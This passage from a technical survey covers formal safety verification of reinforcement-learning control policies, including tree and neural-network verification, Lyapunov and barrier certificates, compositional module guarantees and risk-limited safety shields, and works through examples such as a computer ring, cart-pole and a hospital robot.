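Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the policy for the ring of ten computers always reboots machine 3 when it is down, whatever the condition of the other nine. With a tree, the inspector can find every leaf that is reachable when machine 3 is down and check its action. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the tree. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues prove that this kind of question is coNP-complete, so no method can answer it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. In the worst case, the known methods take time that grows exponentially,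 much like trying all 512 combinations of the other nine machines.

They found a similar difference for two other questions: whether changing at most a given number of inputs would change the output, and how many possible inputs produce a "yes". But finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision was hard even for their tree-like models.

These results compare models of similar size, and a tree may have to be much larger than a network to do the same job. A full tree for the ring has 1,024 leaves, while a small network for it has 99 parameters. Checking the tree could therefore take longer, even though checking time grows more slowly with size for trees than for networks. The results also concern the worst case, and many real networks are easier to check.

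Kohler and colleagues tested how verification time grows. For each task, they generated 500 random questions of the form "is there a state in this region for which the policy chooses an action in that range?" For a lunar lander, a useful question would be whether the policy ever pushes the craft downwards when it is close to the ground. Verification time rose steeply as the neural networks became larger and slower. But they timed only neural networks, because trees would have needed different software, so the experiment doesn't show that trees are faster to check. The questions were also random, and they say writing questions that cover every risk is still an open problem.

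### Why the environment removes much of the advantage

In a closed loop, each action changes the state on which the next decision depends. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that this makes even trees very hard to verify. With no time limit, whether the system reaches its goal without entering a forbidden state is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. This is true even if the environment only moves the state as the action specifies, because a tree in such an environment can imitate any computer program. With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

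The difficulty comes from repeated splitting. If a set of states crosses a threshold in the tree, the software has to follow each part separately, and each part may split again at the next decision. A tree with three leaves could produce up to $3^{25}$ sets after 25 decisions, or about 850 billion. In practice, most sets fall entirely on one side of a threshold, so far fewer sets result. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of threshold crossings usually mattered more than the size of the tree.

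Trees even have a disadvantage here. A network's output usually changes gradually, so similar states lead to similar actions and the states in the set stay close together. A tree can switch from a hard push left to a hard push right at a threshold, so two almost identical states may quickly move apart.

Schilling and colleagues wrote software that follows sets of states through a tree and through the physics between decisions. Checking only at the moments of decision could miss a drone that leaves its safe corridor and then returns. They verified trees of five to nine nodes for three standard control tasks and a 177-node tree that flies a quadrotor with six state variables. For a five-node cart-pole tree, the software eventually reached no new states, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

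The quadrotor also allows a rough comparison with a neural network. Other researchers had verified the network that this tree imitates, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 groups, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree for all the starting states at once, and their paper gives the time as 6.5 minutes in the text and 84 seconds in a table. This suggests that trees can still be quicker to verify in a closed loop, although the methods also differed. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a harder cart-pole task in which the pole starts out hanging down.

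### Beyond the first ten steps

Bastani and colleagues had proved safety on cart-pole for ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) made 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER and tried to prove that each would keep the pole up and the cart on its track for 200 steps. They could not prove this for any tree, and they found actual failures for 20 of them.

Most of these trees played poorly, so their failures are not very surprising. But three scored near the maximum, and two of these could also fail. One failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. For the third tree, the researchers found neither a proof nor a failure. In this task the agent earns a reward for every step until it fails, so the reward did measure safety, but such rare failures barely affected the average.

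König and colleagues also used failed proofs to improve trees trained by a different method. When the verifier finds a set of states that breaks the rule, their method traces back from those states to an earlier point from which the agent might still recover. It then starts half of the new training episodes there, and the verifier checks the resulting tree again.

In MountainCarContinuous, where a weak car must climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every allowed starting position. The same process without the targeted starting states succeeded in 46 runs, so repeated training and checking explains much of the success. Average reward rose from 84 to 92.

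The cart-pole results were weaker. The average number of steps with a safety proof rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no run reached 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score in ordinary episodes fell from 496 to 423. One likely reason is that the new training episodes lasted at most 200 steps, while the score counts up to 500.

### Does the policy have to be readable?

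Software can prove that a policy's actions stay within certain limits without anyone understanding the policy, and it can often do this for an ordinary neural network. Many recent proofs use a certificate, a function that lets the software check a condition at each state instead of following states through time. If the condition holds everywhere in a region, the guarantee has no time limit.

To show that a system reaches its target, researchers can use a Lyapunov function $V$, the energy-like measure behind the projection layers of Donti and colleagues. $V$ is zero at the target. The verifier has to prove that everywhere else in the region, $V$ is positive and its rate of change under the policy, $\dot V$, is negative. If the system also can't leave the region, it must approach the target.

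Suppose a state $x$ changes at the rate $x + u$, where a neural network chooses $u$, and let $V = x^2$. Then $\dot V = 2x(x+u)$, so for $V to decrease when $x$ is positive, the network must choose $u$ below $-x$. Without interpreting any of the neurons, the verifier can calculate that the network's output lies between −1.3 and −0.9 for all states between 0.5 and 0.6. Since −0.9 is below −0.6, the condition holds for the whole interval. If the calculated limits are too loose to show this, the verifier splits the interval and tries again.

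The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of state variables. If each variable needs ten intervals, a system with two variables has 100 pieces and one with six has a million. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) show how much this growth can matter. They trained one network to control each system and another to serve as its Lyapunov function.

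| System | State variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small systems, such as a pendulum | 2 | Proof that the system reaches a small region around the target and stays there | 3–4 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 6 | Proof that the system never leaves a certain region | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, though over a million simulated flights reached the target | – |

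In the largest system, the researchers often still found states that broke the certificate's conditions, despite the successful flights.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, have since verified a neural controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Their certificate shows that nearby paths move closer together over time. Training took less than ten minutes and produced the controller, the certificate and a verified region. However, the method checks $2^n$ corner cases for $n$ variables, which is 1,024 for this quadrotor and over a billion for a system with 30 variables.

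None of the tree policies above had a proof for a system this large, so a policy does not need a readable structure to be verified. The proofs differ in too many ways to show which kind of policy is easier to verify. For example, Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole proof took 3.9 seconds and Li and colleagues' took 21 hours, but the faster proof used a polynomial approximation of the physics and covered only one leaf of the tree.

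### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function is useful when the agent has a target to reach. For a rule such as "never hit the wall", researchers often use a barrier function $B$, which must be negative in every forbidden state. A control barrier function also satisfies

$$\max_u \dot B(x,u) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0$$

at every state where $B$ is zero or more. Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition allows $B$ to fall while it is large, but requires that some action can stop it from falling when it reaches zero. A system that starts with $B \ge 0$ can therefore always avoid the forbidden states.

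For the car, a suitable barrier is the gap minus the stopping distance:

$$B = \text{gap} - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

While the car brakes, both terms shrink at the same rate, so $B$ stays constant. If the car continues at 10 m/s, $B$ falls by 5 m between decisions. At a gap of just over 16 m, $B$ is just over 6 m, so the car can wait until the next decision to brake and still have 1 m left. At a gap of just over 14 m, it can't wait, because $B$ would fall from 4 m to −1 m.

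Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verified six neural network barrier functions. Five took between 1.7 and 145 seconds, and the sixth took 36 minutes and required about 3 million regions. An older solver timed out on two of the functions and took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two others, which the new method verified in under 6 seconds each.

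These proofs show that a safe action exists in every state of the region, but not that a particular policy chooses it. For example, the car's barrier is valid with either threshold, even though the 14 m tree crashes. To verify a particular policy, researchers have to replace the maximum over all actions with the action the policy takes, and allow for the time between decisions.

### Structure in the certificate

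Some structured priors make verification easier without making the policy any more readable. The networks in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) are designed so that $V$ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever their weights, which leaves the verifier fewer conditions to check. The method still has to be extended to systems with more variables.

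Researchers usually train a certificate on sample states, verify it over the whole region and train again if the proof fails. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) instead trains on whole sets of states, so that verification becomes part of training. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them. A wrong proposal wastes time but can't produce a false proof, provided the checker is sound and the problem is stated correctly.

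Guarantees remain difficult to prove for large systems. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tested a ring in which each part influences its neighbor. The verified region filled 87% of the state space with two parts but only 0.85% with eight. Part of this drop is geometric, since a region that covers 93% of the range in each of eight directions fills only 56% of the space. But 0.85% corresponds to about 55% of the range in each direction, so the guarantee did become much narrower. The verified region for a standard linear controller was smaller still, at 0.55%.

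*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports full verification for some systems with random disturbances and three to five variables. A method based on random samples handled up to ten variables, but its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence and excludes a small part of the state space.

All of these closed-loop proofs also depend on the model of the environment. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) requires verifiers to prove that a neural controller stabilizes a quadrotor, but it replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them, which makes the mathematics easier for the software. To apply such a proof to the original equations, someone would also have to bound the approximation's error.

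## Can guarantees for separate modules be combined into one for the whole task?

Proofs about a policy get harder as the task gets longer and the system gets more variables. A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by splitting the task into stages, then training and checking a separate policy for each one. If the policies run one at a time, and each stops where the next can safely start, the designer can use simple arithmetic to combine their guarantees into one for the whole task. But in the main experiments so far, researchers have either estimated the separate guarantees from test runs or proved guarantees that are too weak to rely on.

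### Promises that fit together

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. One module drives it to the elevator, another takes it up, and a third drives it to the ward. Each module has an entry set, the states it may start from, and an exit set, the states in which it may hand over. The module is guaranteed to reach its exit set from any state in its entry set with at least a stated probability. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning because the guarantee assumes that the module starts in its entry set.

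If each module's exit set lies inside the next one's entry set, the probabilities multiply. Three modules that each succeed with probability at least 0.95 give

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

For an overall guarantee of 0.95, each of the three modules needs a guarantee of about 0.983, and each of ten modules would need 0.995. This doesn't require failures to be independent, because the second module's guarantee covers every state it accepts, even if the first module always leaves the robot in the most difficult one.

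If a module can finish in even one state outside the next module's entry set, the combined bound is useless. For example, the elevator module's entry set might include only states where the robot faces within 20° of the doors, while the first module sometimes hands over at 25°. The first module's guarantee doesn't limit how often this happens, so it could happen on every trip. The guaranteed probability of success for the whole trip is then zero, even if the robot does well in practice.

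A high average success rate isn't enough either. A module that fails from only 1% of its entry states will pass 99% of tests that start from random entry states. But if the module before it always ends in one of the bad states, the robot will never reach the ward.

### Working out what each module must achieve

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, turned this reasoning into a training method. They tested it on a labyrinth with lava in some rooms. The agent had to have at least a 0.95 probability of getting from one corner to another without touching lava.

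Neary and colleagues start with a high-level model, a small Markov decision process whose actions are the modules. Each of its states is a group of real states from which the same modules can start. Module $c$ leads to the next group with probability $p_c$ and otherwise to a failure state. For any two modules, the exit set of one must lie entirely inside the other's entry set or not overlap it. They prove that if every module succeeds within its time limit with probability at least $p_c$ from every entry state, the real system reaches the goal with at least the probability calculated from the model.

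The software then looks for the least demanding set of requirements that would still meet the target:

$$\min \sum_c p_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{reaching the goal}) \ge 0.95$$

Modules that aren't on the chosen route get a requirement of zero, so the software doesn't train them. When a module falls short of its requirement, the software trains it, tests it, and solves the problem again. Once a module has reached its training limit, the software treats the module's measured success rate as the highest it can achieve.

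The labyrinth had 1,600 states and 12 modules, and each action had a 10% chance of going wrong. The software first chose a short route of four modules through the lava rooms. One of these modules needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88. A route can't succeed more often than its weakest module, so training the other three better couldn't have brought this route up to the target. The software then switched to a longer route that avoided the lava. Its five modules each needed a success rate of about 0.99, and the route met the target.

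The whole process took fewer than 2 million training steps, while a single policy for the entire labyrinth took about 30 million. Neary and colleagues say this comparison isn't fair, because the designers gave the modules useful information about where to start and stop.

A longer version of the work, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), also tested whether modules could be reused. The researchers built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained on them in turn. By the fourth, the software could assemble a route entirely from existing modules and predict that it would meet the target, without any training or testing in that labyrinth.

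### Were the module probabilities proved?

The theorem is proven, but Neary and colleagues estimated the success rates they put into it. They ran each module 300 times from random entry states and used the share of successes. This measures the average success rate, whereas the theorem needs the rate from the worst entry state.

The samples were also small for this purpose. A module that succeeds in 297 of 300 runs might really fail 2.5% of the time, and five such modules would complete the route only 88% of the time. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, but found that the model's predictions closely matched the measured success rate of the whole system. This is good evidence for a labyrinth in which they tested the whole system, but weaker evidence for a new arrangement of rooms, where a module may follow a different one that tends to finish in different states.

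A target of 0.95 is also low for safety. In the model, running out of time and touching lava are the same failure, so the guarantee would allow the agent to touch lava on 1 trip in 20. If three modules had to keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000, each could fail about once in 30,000 runs. Showing this by testing would take roughly 90,000 runs per module without a failure.

### A test on a real robot

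In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) used the method to drive a Warthog, a wheeled ground robot, around a building. To leave some room for error at each handover, they required each module to finish within 1 m and 23° of the planned position and heading, but the next module could start from anywhere within 3 m and 29°.

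The first route had six modules, each tested in 100 simulated runs. Five succeeded at least 97% of the time and one only 90%. After more training, the weak module succeeded every time, and the product of the six estimated success rates was 0.951. The robot then completed the route in the real world, following paths almost indistinguishable from the simulated ones.

The researchers next blocked the robot's route with a barricade. The software planned a new one around the other side of the building, reusing two modules and training four more. This combination passed five runs in a row in a detailed simulator that included the robot's own software, but it failed on the real robot. One module could never turn the robot to the heading it needed, probably because the simulator did not accurately model turning on loose gravel.

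Neary and colleagues could see which module had failed, so they didn't have to retrain the whole system. They changed the headings at which this module started and finished so that the robot could turn less sharply. The modules before and after it had to match the new headings, so they had to retrain all three. The robot then completed the route consistently. Modularity made the repair easier, but the guarantee didn't predict the failure because it applied only to the simulator. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses the related problem of how much of a proved guarantee still holds when a system's dynamics change.

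### Proving the probabilities instead

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, replaced the estimates with proofs. They train each module together with a certificate $V$, which plays a similar role to a Lyapunov or barrier function but allows for random disturbances. $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state and at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state. Until the agent reaches its target, $V$ must fall on average at each step. A quantity that starts at 1 and tends to fall has at most a $1/\lambda$ chance of ever climbing to $\lambda$, so

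$$P(\text{reach the target and avoid danger}) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the module succeeds at least 90% of the time. Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound, about 92% in their example, by using the fact that the agent needs several steps to reach any danger.

They tested the method on a simulated agent that crosses a building of nine rooms while random noise disturbs its movements. With a single policy for the whole journey, the agent sometimes hit a wall, and the software couldn't prove any guarantee. When the researchers split the journey into moves between rooms, the software proved guarantees for nine of them. The route to the goal used three of these moves, with success probabilities of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives a guarantee of about 33% for the whole journey.

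A 33% guarantee would allow the agent to fail on two trips out of three. To guarantee 95% success with three modules, each would need a bound of 98.3%, but the best bound for any move was 75.1%. The true success rate is probably much higher than 33%, since the agent didn't hit a wall in any of the plotted runs, and the researchers acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight. The proof also requires a correct model of the dynamics and the noise.

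Other work tries to avoid needing a guarantee from every entry state. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) describes agents that cross rooms while avoiding adversaries. The method estimates how often an agent enters a room in each state, so a module doesn't need to work equally well from all of them. It needs only four policies, one for each exit direction. The researchers trained these in nine rooms and reused them in buildings of other sizes. However, the entry frequencies depend on the previous module, so a new combination may need new estimates.

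The same difficulty appears in robotics. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner that chains separately trained skills, such as pulling an object closer with a hook. Nobody knows the distribution of states from which each skill will start, so the planner can't calculate directly whether an action is valid. The work also shows why a planner shouldn't add up the skills' scores. If nine skills score 1 and one scores 0, the total is 9 out of 10, but the plan is certain to fail.

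### A readable task is not a verified policy

Structure in the description of a task can help an agent learn without guaranteeing anything about the result. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks as diagrams of stages. In one example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. It earns nothing in the first stage. Finding coffee moves it to the second, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration in either stage ends the task with no reward.

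The diagram is easy for people to read and lets the agent learn about both stages from one experience. If the agent reaches the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but it can still learn how to get there for when it does have coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points. The robot completed about nine laps per episode, while the same learning algorithm without this method was no better than random after 30 million steps.

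A modular version, with a separate policy for each move between stages, completed only about six laps. Each policy ran at full speed to its own target and overshot, which left the next policy badly placed to turn round. Entry and exit sets can prevent this. In a version of the labyrinth with a rolling ball, Neary and colleagues required the ball to be moving at no more than 0.5 m/s when one module handed over to the next.

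Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that sharing experience between stages leads to an optimal policy, but only for an agent that stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. A trained network might break a decoration on 1 trip in 50, and the diagram wouldn't show it.

The diagram can be a poor guide to the rewards used in training. To speed up learning, the researchers tested an adjusted reward that gives the agent 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has found coffee, where someone who had read only the diagram would expect zero. The adjustment doesn't change which policy is best, because wandering around forever would earn the same total.

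### When modules don't take turns

The ability to combine guarantees is probably the strongest safety argument for modular design in tasks that modules carry out one after another. Engineers can check each module separately, find out which one failed to meet its guarantee, and reuse the others, all without understanding the neural network inside any of them. The modules that Soligo and colleagues found inside a single network don't offer this benefit, because they have no specified entry and exit sets.

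Modules that take turns can still affect one another through something the designers left out of the entry and exit sets. Suppose the hospital robot's last module passed all its tests with a full battery, but the first two modules use most of the charge. The robot is in the right position at every handover but runs out of charge before it reaches the ward. The designers could add battery charge to the sets, but they would have to do the same for everything else that affects whether the next module succeeds. Each addition gives them more states to test or verify.

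Modules that run at the same time are harder to deal with. Say a car's tires grip as long as its total acceleration stays below 8 m/s². One module brakes at up to 6 m/s² and another steers with a sideways acceleration of up to 6 m/s². Each is safe alone, but because the two accelerations are at right angles, they combine to

$$\sqrt{6^2 + 6^2} \approx 8.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

and the car skids. If each module keeps to 5.5 m/s², the total is at most 7.8 and the tires grip, though the car can no longer brake as hard.

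Contracts for such modules have to hold at every moment, not just at handovers. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts in which, at every step, a component may assume one condition and must guarantee another. In the car, each module can control its own acceleration only while the tires grip, which depends on the other module keeping to its limit. These contracts are circular, but they can still give a valid proof. If both modules have kept to their limits so far, the tires still grip, so both can keep to them at the next step, and neither can be the first to fail. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular contracts of this kind for several agents that act at once.

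Guarantees that depend on each other don't always work. If two drivers each promise to slow down provided the other does, both can keep their promise without slowing down. Conditional guarantees can also look stronger than they are. *ScenicProver* (2025) calculates the probability that a system with learned components satisfies a contract, and it counts a run as satisfying the contract whenever the assumption is false. The contract "if the camera can see the lane markings, the car stays in its lane" would therefore be satisfied with probability 1 on a road where snow hid the markings, even if the car left its lane. Someone has to check separately how often the assumption holds.

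*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026), the newest successor to the labyrinth work, extends it to teams. It uses a maze in which a rook, a knight and a king press plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne. Each part of the task has a contract with a time limit and a required probability of success, and the software learns which piece is best suited to it. On three test problems, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final test, and comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train.

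These success rates are again measurements. The theory also assumes that any agent not involved in the current part of the task can wait without affecting the others. This is true in the maze because the pieces can share a square, so a waiting rook never blocks the king. The assumption would fail for two robots in a narrow hospital corridor, because one could block the other by standing still.

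## Can a shield make a learning agent safe?

A guarantee for a module covers only the policy that engineers tested or verified, so they have to check the module again whenever they retrain it. A shield avoids this problem because it is a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes. It uses a model of the environment to work out how risky the action is, and blocks it if the risk is too high. The policy can therefore keep learning, even if it is a neural network that nobody understands. The structured prior is in the model of the environment, not in the policy.

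A shield can prevent all accidents, even during training, if the model is right and the shield receives the true state. But a shield this strict may leave the agent little freedom, so many shields permit a small risk at each step. These risks can add up to a large one over a long run.

### From a model to a blocked action

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a shield. The designer first writes an abstract model that keeps only what matters for safety. For the ring of ten computers, this model could include the 40 numbers that describe when machines fail and omit the payments for working machines. The designer then states the specification, for example that machines 3 and 8, which hold the only copies of the hospital's records, must never both be down.

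Next, software calculates the risk of every action in every state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define this risk as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest chance of breaking the specification that any policy could achieve from the next state $s'$. The formula therefore assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. In the ring, the administrator can avoid all further risk by rebooting machine 3 or machine 8 at every step, so $p_{\min}$ is 0 unless both are already down. The risk of an action is then just the chance of losing both machines at the next step.

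Rebooting machine 3 or machine 8 carries no risk. The table gives the risk of every other action.

| Current state | Risk of rebooting neither 3 nor 8 |
|---|---|
| Both up, both predecessors up | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
| Both up, one predecessor down | 0.525 × 0.05 = 2.6% |
| Both up, both predecessors down | 0.525 × 0.525 = 27.6% |
| Machine 3 down, machine 8 up, both predecessors up | 0.9525 × 0.05 = 4.8% |

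Finally, the shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1%, the agent may do anything in the first situation but must reboot machine 3 or 8 in the other three. With a limit of zero, it must reboot machine 3 or 8 in all four. The records are then safe, but the agent never reboots the other eight machines.

A risk limit of zero gives an absolute guarantee, and the software can enforce it without probabilities, using only a list of each action's possible outcomes. It first marks the forbidden states, then works backwards, marking every state where all the available actions could lead to a marked state. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

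*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to intervene. Masking limits the agent's choice to a list of permitted actions. Replacement lets the agent propose any action, but substitutes a safe one, such as braking, if the proposal is too risky. Projection substitutes the permitted action closest to the proposal, as the projection layers of Donti and colleagues do inside the network.

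When every available action exceeds the risk limit, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the least risky ones, so even the limit on single actions doesn't hold in every state.

### What happens to accidents and reward

Könighofer and colleagues tested shields on simulated delivery drones in grid worlds. In one test, a second drone could try to hit the first, and the shield ruled out any collision. The shielded agent never crashed and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward but crashed repeatedly during training.

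In the other test, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. The researchers tried limits of 0%, 3% and 5% on the risk of hitting a building within 20 steps. Agents with a 3% or 5% limit learned faster and earned more reward than an agent with no shield. The agent with a 0% limit had to fly all the way round a building, so it earned less reward than the agents with the 3% and 5% limits.

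Pranger and Könighofer found similar results in two other grid worlds. In the first, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside a lava field. With a limit of 1% or 0.1%, it soon earned a high reward and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, though the reward curve alone might not show this. In the second, the agent had to avoid an adversary. With a limit of zero, it quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low and the adversary kept catching it.

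These results show what a shield can do with a correct model. Pranger and Könighofer's software generated each model directly from the game, so the model was guaranteed to match it. For a real drone, someone has to write the model by hand or learn it from data.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three ways of intervening using five learning algorithms and two systems, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. All the methods kept the systems safe. Replacement gave the highest reward on average, although it is comparatively simple.

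A penalty for each intervention improved performance further. One possible reason is that, without the penalty, an agent may propose a dangerous shortcut, make a safe detour because the shield intervenes, and still collect the full reward. It then has little incentive to stop proposing the shortcut. As another remedy, Könighofer and colleagues suggest crediting the reward to the action the agent actually took.

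Krasowski and colleagues' guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances. The model may also include behavior that never occurs, which only makes the shield stricter. Designers often weaken the specification to exclude harm the agent couldn't have prevented, so a shielded car may count as safe even if another driver runs into it.

The number of states also limits shielding. Könighofer and colleagues write that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but the ring has more than a billion with only 30 machines. Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists every state individually, so it only works on small problems.

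### Small risks add up

Suppose a shield permits any action with a risk of at most 1%, and the agent takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps. Its chance of at least one accident is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Even the smallest risk in the table for the ring, 0.25%, gives a 22% chance of losing the records if the agent takes it 100 times. This can happen even when the shield works as designed, because it calculates each risk as if the agent will behave perfectly from then on, which the agent never does.

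Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this. In their example, the chance of an accident within four steps must not exceed 10%, and the agent can take a certain risky action once without exceeding that limit. Their kind of shield permits the action at every step, so the agent can violate the specification without the shield intervening. They accept this because a shield that counted past risks would be harder to compute and would restrict agents even when those risks had not led to an accident. Pranger and Könighofer's tool also evaluates each action separately, so a threshold of 0.01 doesn't limit accidents to 1% of episodes.

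Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, asked whether a shield could limit the risk of the whole run without blocking any policy that is safe enough. They proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some problems have no such shield.

Their proof uses a problem with only five states. A coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right corridor, and in each corridor it can take a safe route or one that always ends in a crash. The chance of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that crashes only in the left corridor meets this limit, as does one that crashes only in the right, because each has a 50% chance of crashing. A policy that crashes in both corridors is certain to crash.

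If the robot chooses the crash route in the left corridor, whether the shield should block it depends on what the robot would have done in the right corridor, and the shield has no information about that. Allowing the crash route in both corridors lets through a policy that exceeds the limit, but blocking it in either one interferes with a policy that is within the limit. The problem disappears when the limit is zero, because the shield can then block every action that might lead to a crash without interfering with any acceptable policy.

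Designers therefore have to give up either the guarantee of staying within the limit or some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the other side. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it permits both crashes. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other side, so it keeps to the limit but blocks both crashes. Their saturated shields fall between these two. They keep to the limit and can't permit any further policy without exceeding it. In the example, one saturated shield permits a crash on the left and another permits a crash on the right, so someone has to choose which crash to permit.

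The researchers build such shields gradually. They start with a strict shield and go through a log of choices the agent has tried to make. For each choice, they calculate the highest risk that any policy could run over the whole task if the shield also permitted it. They permit the choice only if this risk is within the limit. The shield must account for the agent's earlier choices, because an action may be acceptable only if the agent has avoided other risks.

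An online version of the shield adds permissions while the agent works, but only between episodes. If it added them during an episode, it could permit the crash on the left whenever the robot went left and the crash on the right whenever the robot went right. The robot would then always crash, even though each version of the shield was safe on its own.

The table shows results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. The limit on the chance of an accident was 20%. In each cell for a shield, the first number is the chance of an accident and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The "step limit" shield blocks any action that is much riskier than the safest one available.

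| Task | No shield | Strict shield | Step limit | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 6.2% / 87% |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% |

In two of the four tasks, the step limit permitted every action, and the agent's risk stayed above 20%. In the corridor task, the agent's risk was already acceptable without a shield, yet the strict shield blocked 98% of its choices. The online shield kept to the limit every time and was much less restrictive than the strict shield.

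The online shield is also slower and uses more memory. On the small drone map, it handled about 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,700 for the strict shield, and used 432 MB of extra memory instead of less than 2 MB. This overhead is modest, but the largest of these models had only 87,000 states.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

A simpler way to limit risk over the whole run is to give each step its own risk allowance. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a backup policy to be as safe as possible, and let the main policy act only if the backup could take over afterwards with a risk below the current allowance. They prove that the whole run stays within the overall limit if the allowances add up to no more than that limit and the backup policy meets it from the start.

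Splitting the risk limit evenly across steps tends to be too cautious. If the ring's overall limit is 5% for 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%. Every risky action in the table exceeds that, so the agent can only reboot machines 3 and 8. But 20 steps at 0.25% each would carry a total risk of 4.9%, which is under the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a running balance, from which they subtract only the immediate risk of each step.

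In other methods, the agent divides the budget among the states it might reach next. If the remaining budget is $y$, the agent chooses an action $a$ and a budget $v(s')$ for each possible next state, subject to

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \le y$$

Before the coin toss in the corridor example, the robot could assign a budget of 100% to the left corridor and 0% to the right, since these average 50%. The shield would then permit the crash route only on the left. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because the robot has to reveal its plans for both corridors in advance.

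The extra choices make learning harder. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method with ProbShield, which divides the budget among next states, on four small tasks with known probabilities. Their method earned more reward on all four, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with colored bombs. On one task, it was safe in 95.1% of episodes, which was below the 96% target but within measurement error.

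### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of these calculations require transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent normally doesn't have. Estimating them from experience and treating the estimates as exact is dangerous when data are scarce. Suppose the administrator has watched machines 3 and 8 for 20 steps each, with their predecessors up, and neither has failed. The estimated failure rate is zero, so the shield calculates no risk and permits everything. But the true rate is 5%, and at that rate each machine had a 36% chance of running for 20 steps without failing.

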